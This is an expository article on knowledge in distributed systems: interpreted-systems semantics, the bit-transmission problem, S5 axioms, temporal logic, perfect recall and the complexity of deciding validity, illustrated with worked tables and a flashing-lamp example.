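# Knowledge and awareness in distributed systems: semantics, memory and verification

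## How knowledge is defined in a distributed system

A distributed system is a collection of components that hold separate information and coordinate by exchanging messages. Researchers call these components agents, whether they are processes in a computer network, robots, programs or people. No agent sees the whole system, and each can act only on what it has stored, observed or received. Yet designers set tasks that depend on the whole system, such as keeping all copies of a database in agreement or ensuring that two machines never write to the same file at once. A designer therefore has to work out what each agent can tell about the rest of the system from the information it holds.

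Computer scientists define knowledge in a distributed system using epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation compatible with the agent's information. Researchers have used this definition to prove that some coordination tasks are impossible, to write programs whose steps depend on what an agent knows, and to check protocols automatically. The definition gives agents unlimited powers of reasoning, so some extensions add awareness, a limit on which facts an agent can consider or compute.

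### The bit-transmission problem

The standard example is a sender, S, that has to get a single bit to a receiver, R, over an unreliable line. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) returns to it throughout. S starts with the bit, and R starts with nothing. In any round the line may lose a message in either direction, but a message that isn't lost arrives in the round it was sent. Loss is the only fault, so R never receives a wrong value. S sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement (an "ack"). R sends nothing until it receives the bit, then sends an ack in every later round.

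The informal explanation of this procedure uses the word "know". S has to keep sending because, before an ack arrives, it does not know whether R has the bit. R has to keep acknowledging because it never knows whether an ack got through. A formal model has to define when such statements are true.

At each moment, every agent is in a local state, which comprises all the information the agent has, as the modeller represents it. Fagin and colleagues give S four local states. In 0 and 1, S holds that bit and has received no ack, and in (0, ack) and (1, ack), it holds that bit and has received an ack. R has three local states: λ, in which it has received nothing, and 0 and 1, in which it has received that bit. The environment's state contains everything else that is relevant, which here is a list of who sent a message in each round so far. A global state combines the environment's state with the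 local states of all agents. For example, (⟨⟩, 0, λ) is the global state in which the list is empty, S holds 0 and R has received nothing.

A run is one complete execution of the system, formally a function r that assigns a global state r(m) to each time m = 0, 1, 2, …. A point (r, m) is run r at time m, and r_i(m) is agent i's local state at that point. Round m is the step from time m − 1 to time m. A system is a nonempty set ℛ of runs, one for each way events could unfold. Time is measured by an external clock that agents may be unable to read. In the example, S cannot read it, because if no ack arrives, S's local state is 0 at both time 3 and time 300.

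The modeller has considerable freedom in choosing the agents and their local states. A buffer that stores undelivered messages can be an agent or part of the environment. Deciding what to include in a person's local state is harder, and Fagin and colleagues ask whether a poker player's should include his unhappy childhood. These choices matter because what an agent knows will depend on its local state. If R's local state recorded only that a message had arrived, and not its content, R would never know the bit, however many copies it received.

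Writing out the runs by hand is tedious even for two agents and one bit, so the textbook generates them from protocols. A protocol for agent i is a function from i's local states to nonempty sets of actions. Under their protocols, S sends the bit in states 0 and 1 and does nothing in (0, ack) and (1, ack), while R does nothing in λ and sends an ack in 0 and 1. A protocol depends only on the local state, so an agent in the same local state at two points has the same options at both.

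Protocols produce runs only in a context, a tuple γ = (P_e, G_0, τ, Ψ):

- P_e is a protocol for the environment. In the example the environment decides afresh in every round whether to deliver what S sends and whether to deliver what R sends, which makes four possible actions.
- G_0 is the set of initial global states, here (⟨⟩, 0, λ) and (⟨⟩, 1, λ).
- τ, the transition function, gives the effect on the global state of each joint action, that is, of one action by the environment together with one by each agent.
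- Ψ, the admissibility condition, is a set of runs. It captures requirements on a whole run that no rule about single steps can impose.

A run is consistent with the agents' protocols in γ if it starts in G_0, each of its steps results from a joint action that the protocols permit, and it belongs to Ψ. The system that represents the protocols in γ consists of all such runs. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) uses the same construction without Ψ.

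If the admissibility condition Ψ contains every run, it includes one in which the line loses every message. The condition Fair keeps only the runs in which a message sent infinitely often eventually arrives. Fagin and colleagues motivate Fair by noting that if each message has at least a fixed positive chance of arriving, independently from round to round, the fair runs together have probability one. Fair does not bound the delay, so any finite series of losses can still happen, and an agent remains as unsure as before whether a particular message has arrived.

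### Knowledge as sameness of local state

A valuation π fixes the truth value of each primitive proposition, which expresses a basic fact, at each global state. The useful propositions for the example are bit = 0, bit = 1, recbit (R has received the bit), recack (S has received an ack), sentbit (S has just sent the bit) and sentack (R has just sent an ack). The pair I = (ℛ, π) is an interpreted system. The analyst adds the propositions to the model, and the agents need not represent them.

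Two points are indistinguishable to agent i if i has the same local state at both. The definition of knowledge is then:

An agent knows a fact at some point in a system's execution if the fact is true at every point where the agent has the same local state. In the notation used here, I is the interpreted system, the point (r, m) is run r at time m, and r_i(m) is agent i's local state at that point. The formula K_i φ means that agent i knows φ, and it is defined by (I, r, m) ⊨ K_i φ if and only if (I, r′, m′) ⊨ φ for every point (r′, m′) of I with r′_i(m′) = r_i(m).

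The symbol ⊨ means that the formula on its right is true at the point on its left. The points (r′, m′) may lie in any run and at any time. Since φ may contain knowledge operators, the definition also covers what one agent knows about another's knowledge. K_R(bit) abbreviates K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1), which means "R knows the value of the bit". The following table traces a run in which S's bit is 0.

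| Time | Round just ended | S | R | K_R(bit) | K_S K_R(bit) | K_R K_S K_R(bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | λ | false | false | false |
| 1 | line loses the bit | 0 | λ | false | false | false |
| 2 | bit arrives | 0 | 0 | true | false | false |
| 3 | line loses the ack | 0 | 0 | true | false | false |
| 4 | ack arrives | (0, ack) | 0 | true | true | false |
| 5 | S is silent, R sends an ack | (0, ack) | 0 | true | true | false |

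A reader can check the entries by hand. *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic* (Sergot, 2008), a set of lecture notes from Imperial College London, drops the environment's record, which leaves only six reachable combinations of local states. With S's state first, they are (0, λ), (0, 0) and ((0, ack), 0), and the same three with 1 in place of 0.

When R is in state λ, both (0, λ) and (1, λ) fit its information. The bit differs between them, so R does not know its value. When R is in state 0, only (0, 0) and ((0, ack), 0) fit its information. The bit is 0 in both, so K_R(bit = 0) is true.

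When S is in state 0, it cannot rule out either of two combinations of local states, (0, λ) and (0, 0). R does not know the bit in (0, λ), so K_S K_R(bit) is false even at times 2 and 3, when R does know it. When an ack arrives, S moves to state (0, ack). Only one combination contains that state, and R knows the bit there, so K_S K_R(bit) becomes true.

R never knows that S knows that R knows the bit, because R's state does not change when S receives its ack. R is in state 0 both in (0, 0), where K_S K_R(bit) is false, and in ((0, ack), 0), where it is true.

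R would still lack this level of knowledge if its local state included a log of every message and every silent round. S falls silent after an ack arrives, but R would see the same silence in a run where every ack had been lost and the line had also lost S's latest copies of the bit. S could acknowledge the ack. If that message arrived, R would gain the missing level, but S would then lack the next one. Common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, therefore cannot arise from messages over such a line.

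What an agent knows also depends on which runs the system contains. Halpern and Moses (2018) point out in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* that if the line always delivered S's messages in the round S sent them, S would know without an acknowledgement that R had the bit. S's local state would have to show that it had already sent the bit, which the four states above do not. In the original system, S learns from an ack that R has the bit only because there is no run in which R acknowledges a bit it has not received.

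### Where the definition comes from

Philosophers defined knowledge in terms of ruling out possibilities before computer scientists did. According to the historical notes of Fagin and colleagues, Georg Henrik von Wright raised the idea of a formal logic of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka wrote the first book on the subject, *Knowledge and Belief*, in 1962. In the possible-worlds account that grew out of this work, an agent knows φ if φ is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. The usual formal model is a Kripke structure, named after the logician Saul Kripke. It consists of a set of worlds, a valuation, and, for each agent, a relation that links every world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. The account does not specify what the worlds are or where the relation comes from.

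Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses defined knowledge for distributed systems in a 1984 conference paper, which they revised for a journal as *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). In their definition, the worlds are the points of the system. Each processor has a "view" at each point, which must be a function of its history (its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and its clock readings if it has a clock). A processor knows whatever is true at all points where it has the same view. Halpern and Moses credit Cynthia Dwork and Stan Rosenschein with independently suggesting particular versions of this definition.

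The choice of view function depends on the application. If the view is the complete history, a processor makes the finest distinctions possible and never forgets what it once knew. If the view is the local state, as in the definition above, a processor may forget, because two different histories can lead to the same state. Halpern and Moses also consider the extreme case in which a processor has the same view at all points. Even then, it knows every fact that is true throughout the system.

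Rohit Parikh and Ramaswamy Ramanujam proposed a closely related semantics in 1985. Their models consist of global histories, which are sequences of events, and each agent observes only some of the events. An agent knows a fact if it holds after every global history that would have looked the same to that agent. *Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) applies this type of semantics to agents without a common clock, in groups whose members pool their information without outsiders noticing. The 1995 textbook by Ronald Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi brought runs, contexts and knowledge together in the form used here.

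### The S5 axioms

Sameness of local state is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because every point has the same local state as itself, and symmetric because the order of the two points does not matter. It is also transitive, because if agent i has the same local state at one point as at a second, and at the second as at a third, it has the same local state at the first and the third. Five principles follow for any interpreted system, any agent i and any formulas φ and ψ.

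- **Distribution:** (K_i φ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ K_i ψ. If φ and φ ⇒ ψ are true at all the points that i cannot rule out, then so is ψ.
- **Knowledge generalisation:** if φ is true at every point of the system, then so is K_i φ. The points that i cannot rule out are among the points of the system.
- **Truth:** K_i φ ⇒ φ. The actual point is one of those at which i has its actual local state.
- **Positive introspection:** K_i φ ⇒ K_i K_i φ.
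- **Negative introspection:** ¬K_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬K_i φ.

Both introspection principles hold because the truth of K_i φ at a point depends only on i's local state there. K_i φ therefore has the same truth value at all points that i cannot tell apart. If i knows φ, then K_i φ is true at all of these points, so i knows that it knows φ. Likewise, if i does not know φ, it knows that it does not.

Logicians call the system with these principles S5, or S5_n when there are n agents. Sergot notes that S5_n is sound and complete for the class of all interpreted systems, which means that its derivable formulas are exactly those true at every point of every such system. Philosophers have long doubted negative introspection as a principle for human knowers. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2018), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, mention those doubts and reply that the logic suits the information-theoretic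 notion of knowledge it describes in computer science and economics.

Narrower classes of systems can obey further laws. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) gives an example with two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether p is true, but she knows that Bob would know p if it were true, and that he would not know it was false if it were false. S5 allows this combination, but it is impossible if p concerns the outside world and has no influence on communication, the robots observe the world once and afterwards only talk to each other, and they never forget anything. If p were false, neither robot would know it. Bob could then tell Alice that he does not know p, and she would conclude that p is false. The robots would have learned this just by talking, although neither had any information about it beforehand, which cannot happen under these assumptions. So p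 must be true. This argument uses only what Alice knows, so she knows p, which contradicts the assumption that she does not know whether p is true.

The same combination arises easily when p is "the line between us is up". Alice sends "Hello" and the message arrives, so Bob knows that the line is up. Alice does not know this, but she knows that if the line is down, Bob cannot tell, because he does not know whether she sent anything. S5 is thus the logic of interpreted systems in general, but assumptions about memory, communication or the environment may require more axioms. Lomuscio and colleagues found another such case in systems where every combination of the agents' local states occurs, so that no agent has any information about another's state.

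### Logical omniscience

Distribution and generalisation together imply that an agent knows every formula that is true throughout the system, including every logical truth, and everything that follows from what it knows. This property, which no actual reasoner has, is called logical omniscience.

Suppose that a process has a 600-digit number N in its local state. The prime factors of N are the same at every point where the process holds that N, so by the definition it knows them, although it may have no feasible way to find them. Fagin and colleagues prove a similar result about a knowledge base, a program that receives facts and answers queries. Its only source of information is a truthful informant, who tells it propositional facts φ_1, …, φ_k about an unchanging world. It then knows a propositional formula ψ exactly when (φ_1 ∧ … ∧ φ_k) ⇒ ψ is a tautology. To answer queries according to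 its knowledge, the program would have to decide whether arbitrary formulas are tautologies, a problem for which nobody has a generally efficient algorithm.

Changing the relation between points does not stop an agent from knowing all the consequences of what it knows. Truth and the two introspection principles depend on reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity, so a modeller who gives up one of those properties can avoid the corresponding axiom. Without reflexivity, for example, an agent can be wrong, and K_i describes belief. Fagin and colleagues stress that distribution and generalisation survive every such change. Both follow from the clause "true at all the points that i considers possible". An agent with false beliefs therefore still believes all their consequences.

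Logical omniscience is appropriate for asking whether a local state contains enough information to settle φ. But if the aim is to predict what a process will compute or do, K_i φ can overstate what the process can work out by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Adding time

"R eventually knows the bit" is a statement about how a run continues, and formulas with only propositions and knowledge operators cannot express it. Their truth depends on the current global state alone, and two runs can be in the same global state and then diverge. At time 0, for instance, the line may be about to deliver the first copy of the bit or about to lose it. Temporal operators look along the run. At a point (r, m):

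- ○φ ("next") is true if φ is true at (r, m + 1).
- □φ ("always") is true if φ is true at (r, m′) for every m′ ≥ m.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≥ m.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at (r, m′) for some m′ ≥ m, and φ is true at every time from m up to but not including m′.

Temporal operators can be combined. *Semantics for Knowledge and Time*, a set of lecture slides by van der Meyden, includes the examples □◇rain, which means that it will rain infinitely many times, and ◇□dead, which means that from some time on the subject is always dead. In the bit-transmission system, ○(sentbit U recack) means that from the first round on, S sends the bit until an ack arrives. The condition Fair is also a temporal formula, (□◇sentbit ⇒ ◇recbit) ∧ (□◇sentack ⇒ ◇recack).

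A specification in the linear-time style is a formula that every run has to satisfy from time 0. The obvious one for this problem is

◇(K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1)),

that is, R eventually knows the bit. The system without an admissibility condition violates it, because of the run in which nothing ever arrives. Under Fair every run satisfies it.

The branching-time style adds path quantifiers, which range over the ways in which a run could continue. Aφ is true at (r, m) if φ is true at (r′, m) for every run r′ of the system that agrees with r up to and including time m. Eφ requires only one such run. A specification in this style is

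A□E◇K_R(bit).

It means that whatever has happened so far, some continuation remains in which R comes to know the bit. The system meets this requirement even without Fair, because while R lacks the bit, S keeps sending it, and the line may deliver the next copy. No linear-time formula has the same meaning, because such a formula is evaluated on each run separately and cannot refer to other runs that branch off from it.

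The path quantifier A and the knowledge operator K_i both range over alternatives to the current run. A ranges over runs with exactly the same past, while K_i ranges over all points at which agent i has its present local state, and the system's past at those points can differ greatly from its actual past.

The order of operators matters when a formula combines knowledge and time. Under Fair, K_S ◇K_R(bit) is true from time 0, meaning that S knows from the start that R will eventually know the bit. K_S K_R(bit) becomes true only when S receives an ack. Once R has the bit, it knows that it will keep sending acks and that one will get through, so K_R ◇K_S K_R(bit) is true. But R never knows that S has already received an ack.

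### Knowledge ascribed from outside

This definition ascribes knowledge to a process from the outside, whether or not the process represents what it knows. S stores a bit and a flag, but has no representation of R, of runs or of the formula K_R(bit). Fagin, Halpern and Vardi state that the notion is external and that a process cannot answer questions based on such knowledge. They contrast it with an older approach in artificial intelligence, which ascribes knowledge to a machine according to the sentences and other symbolic structures in its memory. Halpern and Moses likewise say that the processor need not be "aware" of what it knows or carry out any computation to obtain it.

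They defend the definition by observing that designers customarily argue that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the current packet has arrived, and can safely discard it and go on to the next. Formal proofs about protocols traditionally replaced such reasoning with combinatorial arguments that are hard to follow. The definition of K_i makes the informal argument exact. Fagin and colleagues note that it also matches one way analysts of protocols already use the word "know". Under the definition, "process 2 does not know that process 3 is faulty" means that process 3 is not faulty at some point that process 2 cannot distinguish from the present one.

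Sergot calls interpreted systems a "computationally grounded" semantics because their worlds are configurations that the system can reach, and two worlds are related for agent i when agent i's local state is the same in both. This addresses a complaint from critics of modal logic in computer science, who say that a Kripke model has no clear connection with the states of an actual machine and that nobody can say what its accessibility relation stands for.

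External knowledge also constrains what a process can safely do, whether or not the process computes it. Suppose that a specification allows S to be silent in a round only if R already has the bit, that S follows a deterministic protocol, and that every run meets the specification. If S is silent at one point, it is also silent at every other point where it has the same local state, because its protocol prescribes the same action there. R must therefore have the bit at every point that S cannot distinguish from the first, which is the definition of K_S recbit. Under any such protocol, S is silent only when it knows that R has the bit.

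The argument is strongest in impossibility proofs. If a task requires an agent to know φ, and the agent's complete history is not enough for it to know φ, then no program can perform the task, however much computing power it has. The definition is less useful for designing working programs, because a process may have the information in a form it cannot use. Halpern and Moses concede that a definition of knowledge often has to take computational power into account when knowledge is meant to correspond closely to the actions a processor can perform. This difficulty does not arise in the bit-transmission system, because K_S K_R(bit) is true at exactly the points where recack is true, and S can test for recack by inspecting its own state. The process that holds the 600-digit number has no comparable test for the factors.

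## Perfect recall and what agents remember

Because knowledge depends only on the present local state, an agent can forget. For example, a process that overwrites a 7 in its only register with a 0 no longer knows the old value. Fagin and colleagues regard the ability to model such forgetting as a feature of the framework, since real agents discard information. Many analyses nevertheless assume perfect recall, meaning that agents forget nothing. This assumption changes the laws that knowledge obeys and makes reasoning about knowledge much harder.

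### Perfect recall with and without a clock

An agent without a clock cannot tell how many steps it has spent in the same local state, so a definition of perfect recall should not require it to remember that number. Fagin and colleagues therefore use the agent's local-state sequence, which lists the local states it has gone through so far, without consecutive repetitions. If the agent's states from time 0 to time 4 are s, s, s′, s, s, its local-state sequence at time 4 is s, s′, s. Write (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′) when agent i has the same local state at both points. The definition is then:

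Agent i has perfect recall in a system if it has the same local-state sequence at (r, m) and (r′, m′) whenever (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′).

An agent with perfect recall never returns to a local state it has left, so the agent with states s, s, s′, s, s does not have perfect recall. It is in s at both time 0 and time 4, but its sequence of states, with consecutive repeats removed, is s at time 0 and s, s′, s at time 4.

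Both agents in the bit-transmission problem have perfect recall. R can reach state 0 only from λ, and S can reach (0, ack) only from 0. Neither agent knows how many messages it has sent, but its local state never contained that number, so it has forgotten nothing. A modeller can also guarantee perfect recall by making each process's local state its complete history. The process may still not know the time, because a round in which nothing happens to it leaves its history unchanged.

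In a synchronous system every agent's local state determines the time, so (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′) implies m = m′. Local states then change at every step and no repetitions occur. Perfect recall reduces to a condition on single steps:

if (r, m + 1) ∼_i (r′, m + 1), then (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m).

If an agent with perfect recall cannot tell two runs apart now, it could not tell them apart one step ago. Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi, in *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*, give an equivalent condition that also covers systems without a clock: whenever (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′) and k ≤ m, there is some k′ ≤ m′ with (r, k) ∼_i (r′, k′). The set of runs that agent i considers possible can therefore shrink over time but not grow.

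### A lamp that flashes once

Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, start from a finite model that gives the possible states, the transitions between them and what each agent observes in each state. They obtain different interpreted systems from the same model by varying how much of its observations an agent keeps. If o_0, o_1, … are the agent's observations in a run, its local state at time m is:

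- o_m under observational semantics,
- (m, o_m) under clock semantics,
- o_0 o_1 … o_m under synchronous perfect recall.

With synchronous perfect recall the agent needs no separate clock, because it can count its observations.

A lamp has a hidden timer set to either 1 or 2. The lamp is dark at time 0, flashes once at the set time, and then stays dark. The system has two runs, an early one with the flash at time 1 and a late one with the flash at time 2. The agent observes only whether the lamp is lit. The fact "flashed" is true from the moment of the flash onwards, and the fact "early" is true throughout the early run and false throughout the late one. The table shows what the agent knows about these two facts in the early run.

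| Time | Lamp | Observational | Clock | Synchronous perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | nothing | not flashed | not flashed |
| 1 | lit | flashed | flashed, early | flashed, early |
| 2 | dark | nothing | flashed, early | flashed, early |
| 3 and later | dark | nothing | flashed | flashed, early |

Under observational semantics, the agent has the same local state whenever the lamp is dark. At time 2 the agent cannot rule out that the time is still 0, so it no longer knows that the lamp has flashed. When the lamp is lit, the agent does not know whether it is seeing the early flash or the late one.

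A clock removes that doubt, since a flash at time 1 can only be the early one. Darkness at time 2 also shows that the flash was early, because in the late run the lamp would be lit. From time 3 the lamp is dark in both runs. The agent still knows that the lamp has flashed, but only because the flash comes by time 2 in either run. It no longer knows that the flash was early. With synchronous perfect recall the agent keeps this knowledge, because the observations dark, lit, dark, dark occur only in the early run.

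An agent could also have perfect recall without a clock. Its local state would be its sequence of observations with consecutive repetitions removed, so it would change from "dark" to "dark, lit" and then to "dark, lit, dark". The agent always knows whether the lamp has flashed, but it never knows "early", because it goes through the same three local states in both runs.

### No learning and a unique initial state

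Perfect recall has a near-dual, called no learning, that concerns the future. An agent that does not learn never rules out a run that it once considered possible. An agent's future local-state sequence at (r, m) lists its local states from time m onwards, again without consecutive repetitions. Agent i does not learn if, whenever (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m′), it has the same future local-state sequence at both points. In a synchronous system, this means that if (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m), then (r, m + 1) ∼_i (r′, m + 1).

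The agent may still come to know new facts. Suppose a cloth covers the lamp and the agent sees only a clock. At time 0 it does not know "flashed", and at time 2 it does. But it has not ruled out either run, and it already knew at time 0 that the lamp would have flashed by time 2. Halpern and colleagues trace the condition to Richard Ladner and John Reif's work on blindfold games, where a player follows a fixed strategy and receives no information during play.

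The duality is imperfect because reversing the inequalities in the equivalent condition for perfect recall gives a weaker property than no learning. Under this property, if an agent will reach a local state from one point, it will also reach that state from every point it cannot distinguish from the first. Two runs in which an agent's states are a, b, c, b, c, … and a, c, b, c, b, … have this property, although the agent's futures after a differ in the order of b and c. Halpern and colleagues rejected the weaker property, which two of them had used in earlier papers, because such behaviour does not fit a blindfolded player. The two properties coincide if the system is synchronous or the agent has perfect recall.

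A system has a unique initial state if all its runs start in the same global state. In such a system, no agent can tell one run from another at time 0. The lamp system lacks this property because the timer has two possible initial settings.

### Axioms that link knowledge and time

If nothing restricts what agents remember or learn, no axioms linking knowledge and time are needed. Halpern and colleagues prove that the S5 axioms for knowledge and the usual axioms for linear time are together enough to derive every valid formula. None of the temporal axioms, such as φ U ψ ⇔ (ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ○(φ U ψ))), involves knowledge. Requiring synchrony or a unique initial state adds no valid formulas, because the language cannot express these properties. Adding an operator for "at the previous step" makes them expressible. One can then write a formula for "the time is m", which an agent in a synchronous system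 knows whenever it is true.

Assumptions about memory and learning do produce new laws:

- K_i ○φ ⇒ ○K_i φ, for synchronous systems with perfect recall,
- K_i □φ ⇒ □K_i φ, for all systems with perfect recall,
- ○K_i φ ⇒ K_i ○φ, for synchronous systems with no learning.

To prove the law K_i ○φ ⇒ ○K_i φ, suppose that K_i ○φ is true at (r, m), and let (r′, m + 1) be any point that agent i cannot distinguish from (r, m + 1). By perfect recall, (r, m) ∼_i (r′, m). Since i knows ○φ at (r, m), ○φ is true at (r′, m), so φ is true at (r′, m + 1). This holds for every such point, so K_i φ is true at (r, m + 1).

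The lamp example shows that the law needs both a clock and memory. At time 2 of the early run, the agent with clock semantics knows that "early" will be true at the next step, but at time 3 it does not know "early". Now let φ be "at least one step has passed". At time 0 of the late run, the agent with perfect recall and no clock knows ○φ, because φ is true from time 1 onwards in every run. At time 1 the lamp is still dark and the agent's local state has not changed, so the agent cannot rule out time 0 and does not know φ.

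An agent with perfect recall and no clock satisfies K_i □φ ⇒ □K_i φ. Suppose that K_i □φ is true at (r, m). Take any later time n and any point (r′, n′) with (r′, n′) ∼_i (r, n). By perfect recall there is some k′ ≤ n′ with (r′, k′) ∼_i (r, m). Then □φ is true at (r′, k′), so φ is true at (r′, n′), and K_i φ is true at (r, n).

For synchronous systems with perfect recall, adding K_i ○φ ⇒ ○K_i φ to the axioms for knowledge and time makes them complete. An early draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* contained the conjecture that K_i □φ ⇒ □K_i φ would do the same for systems without a clock, but van der Meyden refuted it in 1994. Completeness requires a stronger axiom:

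(K_i α ∧ ○(K_i β ∧ ¬K_i γ)) ⇒ ¬K_i ¬(K_i α U (K_i β U ¬γ)).

To see why it holds, suppose that agent i knows α now, and at the next step knows β but not γ. Then γ is false at some point (r′, n′) where i has the same local state as at that next step. By perfect recall, i also passed through its present local state in r′, with no other local state in between. So r′ contains a point that i cannot distinguish from the present one, and from that point on i knows α until it knows β, and then knows β until γ is false.

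If the language contains the past-time operator S ("since"), the mirror image of U, the axiom takes the much simpler form (K_i φ S K_i ψ) ⇒ K_i(K_i φ S K_i ψ). The truth of K_i φ depends only on i's local state, so the truth of K_i φ S K_i ψ depends only on i's local-state sequence, which is the same at all points that i cannot distinguish.

The same reasoning about future local-state sequences gives the axiom for no learning, (K_i φ U K_i ψ) ⇒ K_i(K_i φ U K_i ψ). In synchronous systems, ○K_i φ ⇒ K_i ○φ is enough. Suppose that at (r, m) agent i will know φ at the next step, and take any point (r′, m) that i cannot distinguish from (r, m). By no learning, i cannot distinguish (r′, m + 1) from (r, m + 1) either, so φ is true at (r′, m + 1) and ○φ is true at (r′, m). An agent that has a clock and can see the lamp violates this axiom, because at time 0 of the early run it will know "early" at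 the next step but does not yet know that "early" will be true.

### Which knowledge persists

A formula φ is stable in a system if it stays true once it is true, that is, if φ ⇒ □φ is true at every point. "The lamp has flashed" and "R has received the bit" are stable. An agent with perfect recall never forgets a stable fact it knows. Since φ ⇒ □φ is true throughout the system, agent i knows it, so if i knows φ, it also knows □φ. The law K_i □φ ⇒ □K_i φ then gives □K_i φ, so K_i φ is also stable. If agent j also has perfect recall, K_j K_i φ is stable by the same argument, and so on for any depth of nesting.

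The result fails without perfect recall. For example, the agent with clock semantics loses its knowledge of the stable fact "early" at time 3.

An agent with perfect recall can still lose knowledge of a changing fact, most simply because the fact becomes false. An agent with a clock knows at time 0 that it is time 0, but cannot know this at time 1, when it is no longer true. Agents can lose knowledge of their own ignorance in the same way. If agent 1 does not know p, then by negative introspection it knows that it does not know p, and it loses this knowledge when it learns p.

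An agent can also stop knowing a fact that is still true. Suppose an agent sees that a switch is on and then leaves the room, and somebody else could turn the switch off. Even in a run where nobody touches the switch, the agent no longer knows that it is on. The agent still knows that the switch was on when it left, which is a stable fact.

### Deciding whether a formula is valid

A formula is valid for a class of systems if it is true at every point of every system in the class. Halpern and colleagues tabulate how hard it is to decide validity, drawing on earlier results by Halpern and Vardi. The bounds below are functions of the formula's length.

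| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several agents, with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither perfect recall nor no learning | polynomial space | polynomial space | exponential time |
| Perfect recall | doubly exponential time | nonelementary time | undecidable (Π¹₁) |
| No learning, with or without perfect recall | exponential space | nonelementary space | undecidable (Π¹₁) |
| No learning, perfect recall, unique initial state | exponential space | undecidable (Π¹₁) | undecidable (Π¹₁) |
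| No learning, unique initial state | exponential space | undecidable (co-r.e.) | undecidable (co-r.e.) |
| No learning, synchrony, unique initial state | exponential space | exponential space | exponential space |

Synchrony and a unique initial state make no difference in the first two rows, and synchrony makes none in the third.

"Nonelementary" means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time. The number of exponentials depends on the formula's alternation depth, which counts how often nested knowledge operators for different agents alternate. K_1 □K_1 p has depth 1 and K_1 ¬K_2 K_1 p has depth 3. Under perfect recall, deciding a formula of depth d takes time given by a stack of d + 1 twos with a multiple of the formula's length as the top exponent, and Fagin and colleagues state that this is essentially optimal. With 2 as the top exponent, stacks of one, two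 and three twos equal 4, 16 and 65,536, and a stack of four has 19,729 digits. *The Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* reports that alternation has a similar effect when a program checks one given system whose agents have perfect recall.

For the entries marked Π¹₁ or co-r.e., no program can decide validity or even list all the valid formulas. If a finite set of axioms were complete, a program could produce that list by generating every proof in turn. So no finite set of axioms is complete for perfect recall once the language includes common knowledge among two or more agents.

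Perfect recall makes reasoning harder because it constrains whole histories. To show that a formula is not valid, one has to build a system in which it is false at some point. Suppose agent 1 has to consider another situation possible at time 5. If agents may forget, one can add a run that matches agent 1's local state at time 5 and has an unrelated past. Under perfect recall, the new run has to match everything agent 1 has gone through since time 0.

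When agents have perfect recall, a decision procedure has to track how the set of situations that agent 1 considers possible changes over time, and n situations have 2^n subsets. If the formula also concerns what agent 1 knows about agent 2's knowledge, the procedure has to track sets of these sets, so the number of possibilities grows exponentially again. Common knowledge involves chains of agents of every length, so no fixed number of levels of nesting is enough.

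The last row of the table is an exception because all agents know exactly the same facts, so K_i φ ⇔ K_j φ is valid. A unique initial state means that no agent can tell any two runs apart at time 0, and with synchrony and no learning this remains true at every later time. Common knowledge is therefore the same as any one agent's knowledge, and the problem reduces to the single-agent case.

### Finite memory and the most an agent could infer

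Real machines have finite memory. In their 1986 paper, Fagin and colleagues observed that an agent that never forgets needs unbounded memory in general, and called the finite-state machine the canonical example of a machine that does forget. An agent with perfect recall needs a different local state for every sequence of local states it could have gone through. If it receives an arbitrary bit at every time from 0 on, there are 2^101 possible histories by time 100. Storing any one of them takes only 101 bits, so a machine can easily keep a full record of a short interaction, but the record of a long enough interaction will exceed any fixed amount of memory.

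The number of local states also depends on whether the agent has a clock. The agent that watches the lamp with perfect recall and no clock needs three local states. With synchronous perfect recall, it needs a new local state at every step forever, even though nothing happens after time 2.

Analysts still use perfect recall because it gives an upper bound on what an agent could infer from its observations. The complete sequence of observations determines both the latest observation and the time, so if an agent cannot distinguish two points with synchronous perfect recall, it cannot distinguish them under clock or observational semantics either. If the runs and observations stay fixed, an agent with synchronous perfect recall therefore knows every fact about the environment that it would know under the other two. This does not hold for facts about the agent's own ignorance. At time 2 of the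 early run, the agent with observational semantics knows that it does not know whether the lamp has flashed. The agent with perfect recall cannot know this about itself, because it does know whether the lamp has flashed.

The upper bound matters most in security. Halpern and O'Neill, in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, call an agent's action minimally anonymous with respect to an observer if the observer never knows that the agent has performed or will perform it. Suppose that Alice always sets the lamp's timer to 1 and Bob always sets it to 2. An observer with observational semantics never knows who set the timer, so both actions are minimally anonymous, but an observer with a watch finds out at time 1. A proof of anonymity against an observer with synchronous perfect recall also holds for every observer who sees the same things, whatever records that observer keeps.

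Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, chose perfect recall for this reason when they analysed an anonymous broadcast protocol. Messages collide if several agents transmit at once, and an agent that notices a collision can try again. The researchers found unexpected situations in which agents can detect a collision or its absence. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had noticed these situations before.

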